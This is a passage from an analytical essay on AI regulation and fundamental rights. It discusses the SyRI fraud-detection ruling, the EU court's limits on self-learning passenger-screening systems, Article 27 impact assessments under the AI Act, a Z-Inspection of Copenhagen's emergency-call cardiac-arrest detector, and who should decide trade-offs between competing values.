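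The SyRI legislation did not properly balance fraud prevention and privacy, because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The model, its warning signs and the data used in each project were secret. Even the court could not see how the government had validated the model, so it couldn't tell whether SyRI linked fraud to poverty or a migrant background. That risk was real, because the authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. Review by analysts did not solve the problem, because outsiders couldn't see how the analysts made the final selection either.

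The lack of independent review also counted against the government. Each participating body decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and nobody independent assessed a project as a whole before it started. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The government had assessed the data protection risks of the legislation as a whole but not of individual projects, even though it had launched only about five under the new law.

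The court thus never decided how much privacy is worth giving up to catch a given amount of fraud. It found that nobody could judge this without some insight into the model, or at least other safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. It also declined to order the government to disclose its risk models. A future system might therefore be able to keep its warning signs secret from potential fraudsters if an independent body inspected them. Verma and colleagues similarly distinguish transparency from auditability, which means that independent examiners can evaluate a system whether or not it is transparent.

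### Passenger records and self-learning systems

Two years later, the EU's highest court allowed a larger surveillance system to continue under conditions. An EU directive from 2016 requires airlines to send the authorities data on everyone who flies into or out of the Union. Special units automatically check the data against databases and against criteria for suspicious travel to find terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union found a serious interference with privacy but upheld the directive, provided that governments interpret it narrowly. European Digital Rights called the outcome regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*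 (2022).

The judgment follows the steps of the test. The essence of the right was intact because the data mostly concerned air travel and could not include sensitive information such as religion or health. Suitability was harder to establish because, in 2018 and 2019, staff found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches. The Court still thought the system suitable because the system had identified some dangerous passengers and staff had to review every match before passing it on.

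The Court imposed most of its limits at the necessity step. The units may check passengers only against databases of wanted people and objects, and only to fight crimes connected with air travel. After six months, governments may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk, rather than keeping everyone's data for five years. They may extend the checks to all flights within the EU only if there is a real terrorist threat.

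The directive requires the criteria for suspicious travel to be "pre-determined". The Court concluded that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger. The staff review could then become pointless, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court, particularly for being discriminatory.

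Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once a case begins, the judge must be able to examine them, and the passenger must be able to as well, unless letting the passenger see them would threaten state security.

The ruling interprets a word in one directive, so it does not prohibit machine learning in general. It is unclear whether the ruling covers a model that learns during development and then stays fixed until people approve a new version. Such a model doesn't change its own criteria, but the passenger has the same difficulty in court if nobody can explain its matches.

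The Court relied heavily on human review, but in hiring experiments such review often failed to remove bias. The passenger data are somewhat encouraging because staff rejected five out of six matches, so they were not accepting whatever the machine suggested. But the figure does not show how many of the matches they confirmed were wrong, or whether those errors affected some groups more than others.

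### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Both judgments came late. The SyRI legislation had been in force for six years, and the passenger case took almost five. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is meant to make organisations consider such problems before they use a system.

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must carry out the assessment for all listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure. Any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also carry it out. The bank in the earlier example therefore has to assess its loan-scoring model. The retailer does not have to assess its ranking tool, even though hiring is a high-risk use, because selling goods is not a public service.

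The bank would have to describe how it will use the model, for how long and how often. It would then identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer. It would also set out how staff will oversee the model and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority before first using the model, and update the assessment if the facts change.

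An assessment for each project would have filled one of the gaps in SyRI. But Article 27 does not require the bank to show that it needs the model, or that a less intrusive one would not be enough, so the bank could list every harm accurately and go ahead anyway. Data protection law is stricter, because its impact assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a bank can reuse the parts of its data protection assessment that already meet a duty under Article 27. This saves work and could bring the question of necessity into the same document. But the bank might copy over a thorough analysis of data security and write very little about equal treatment.

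The AI Office must provide a template questionnaire that allows such reuse. The official version was still in development after the amendment's adoption, according to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a commercial document. The delay is tolerable because the duty applies only from December 2027. In the meantime, organisations can use academic proposals such as *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which sets out the key elements of a model template.

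### Z-Inspection in Copenhagen

Z-Inspection, described by Roberto Zicari and colleagues in 2021, is a slower method that uses discussion to assess AI systems against the 2019 Guidelines. An independent team of experts from different fields first checks for conflicts of interest and agrees on what to examine. The experts then work through realistic situations with the people who build and use the system. They describe problems in their own words before matching them to the seven requirements, which makes them less likely to miss a problem that a questionnaire does not cover.

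The team also sorts the conflicts it finds into three kinds. In a true dilemma, no option satisfies both values. A practical dilemma exists only because of limits on current technology, time or money. A false dilemma has a third option that nobody had considered. The retailer's conflict between fairness and privacy, for example, is partly practical, because encrypted monitoring of the kind FINDHR built eases it.

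Zicari and colleagues applied the method to a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. By itself, the system recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but it raised more false alarms, and each false alarm could occupy an ambulance that another patient needed. Its alerts included no explanation. In a randomised trial of calls that the system had flagged, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

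The inspection revealed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A complex model may detect more cardiac arrests, but dispatchers may distrust and ignore alerts that come without reasons. They might act on a simpler model's alerts more often, but that model might miss more cases. The team also questioned whether the system worked equally well for callers with different accents and languages.

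An official questionnaire might have shown that the system gave no explanations, but probably not that this could cancel out its advantage in accuracy. However, few deployers can afford to assemble philosophers, lawyers, doctors and engineers for each system. A Z-Inspection team also has no power to stop anything, and the organisation that runs the system can ignore its recommendations.

### Who should have the final say

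Some people think those who run a system should weigh conflicting values case by case. In Copenhagen, the right number of false alarms depends on how many ambulances are available and how far they have to drive, which a legislator in Brussels can't know. Conditions also change faster than laws do. The 2019 Guidelines largely take this approach, although the expert group also called for accountable deliberation and excluded absolute rights from the weighing.

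Others object that this turns rights into preferences, a worry Smuha and colleagues had about ethical principles. The person who loses out has no guaranteed say. With SyRI, for example, the bodies that wanted to use the data also decided whether the data were necessary. Leaving such choices to standards committees gives them to another unelected group.

Courts also weigh rights, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticised them for it. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he argued that rights lose their special force once judges treat them as values to balance against others, because no rational standard exists for the weighing. His objection applies to the last step of the proportionality test, but much less to the earlier steps, which a measure can fail before any weighing begins. A court also hears both sides, publishes its reasons and gains nothing from the outcome, and none of this would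 be true of the police force in the burglary example unless someone required it.

Legislators have a democratic mandate and can prohibit a practice for everyone at once. But legislators also created SyRI and the passenger records system, and judges had to limit both.

The people affected know most about the harm, but they seldom have any power over the decision. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients called the Smart Check experiment disproportionate, but the city carried on. In the SyRI case, the court declared the National Client Participation Council's claim inadmissible, even though the council represents people who depend on benefits. Privacy and human rights groups won the case instead. A vote among those affected would not settle every conflict, because they include both burglary victims and innocent people whom the police keep stopping, and these groups may want opposite things.

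Operators should probably make choices like the one about ambulances, because they have the best information and little to gain from getting it wrong. The case for letting an outsider decide is much stronger when the operator benefits and someone else is harmed, as with SyRI or a bank's loan scoring. Article 27 only partly provides for this, because the bank must notify the authority of its assessment but does not need approval before it starts scoring customers.
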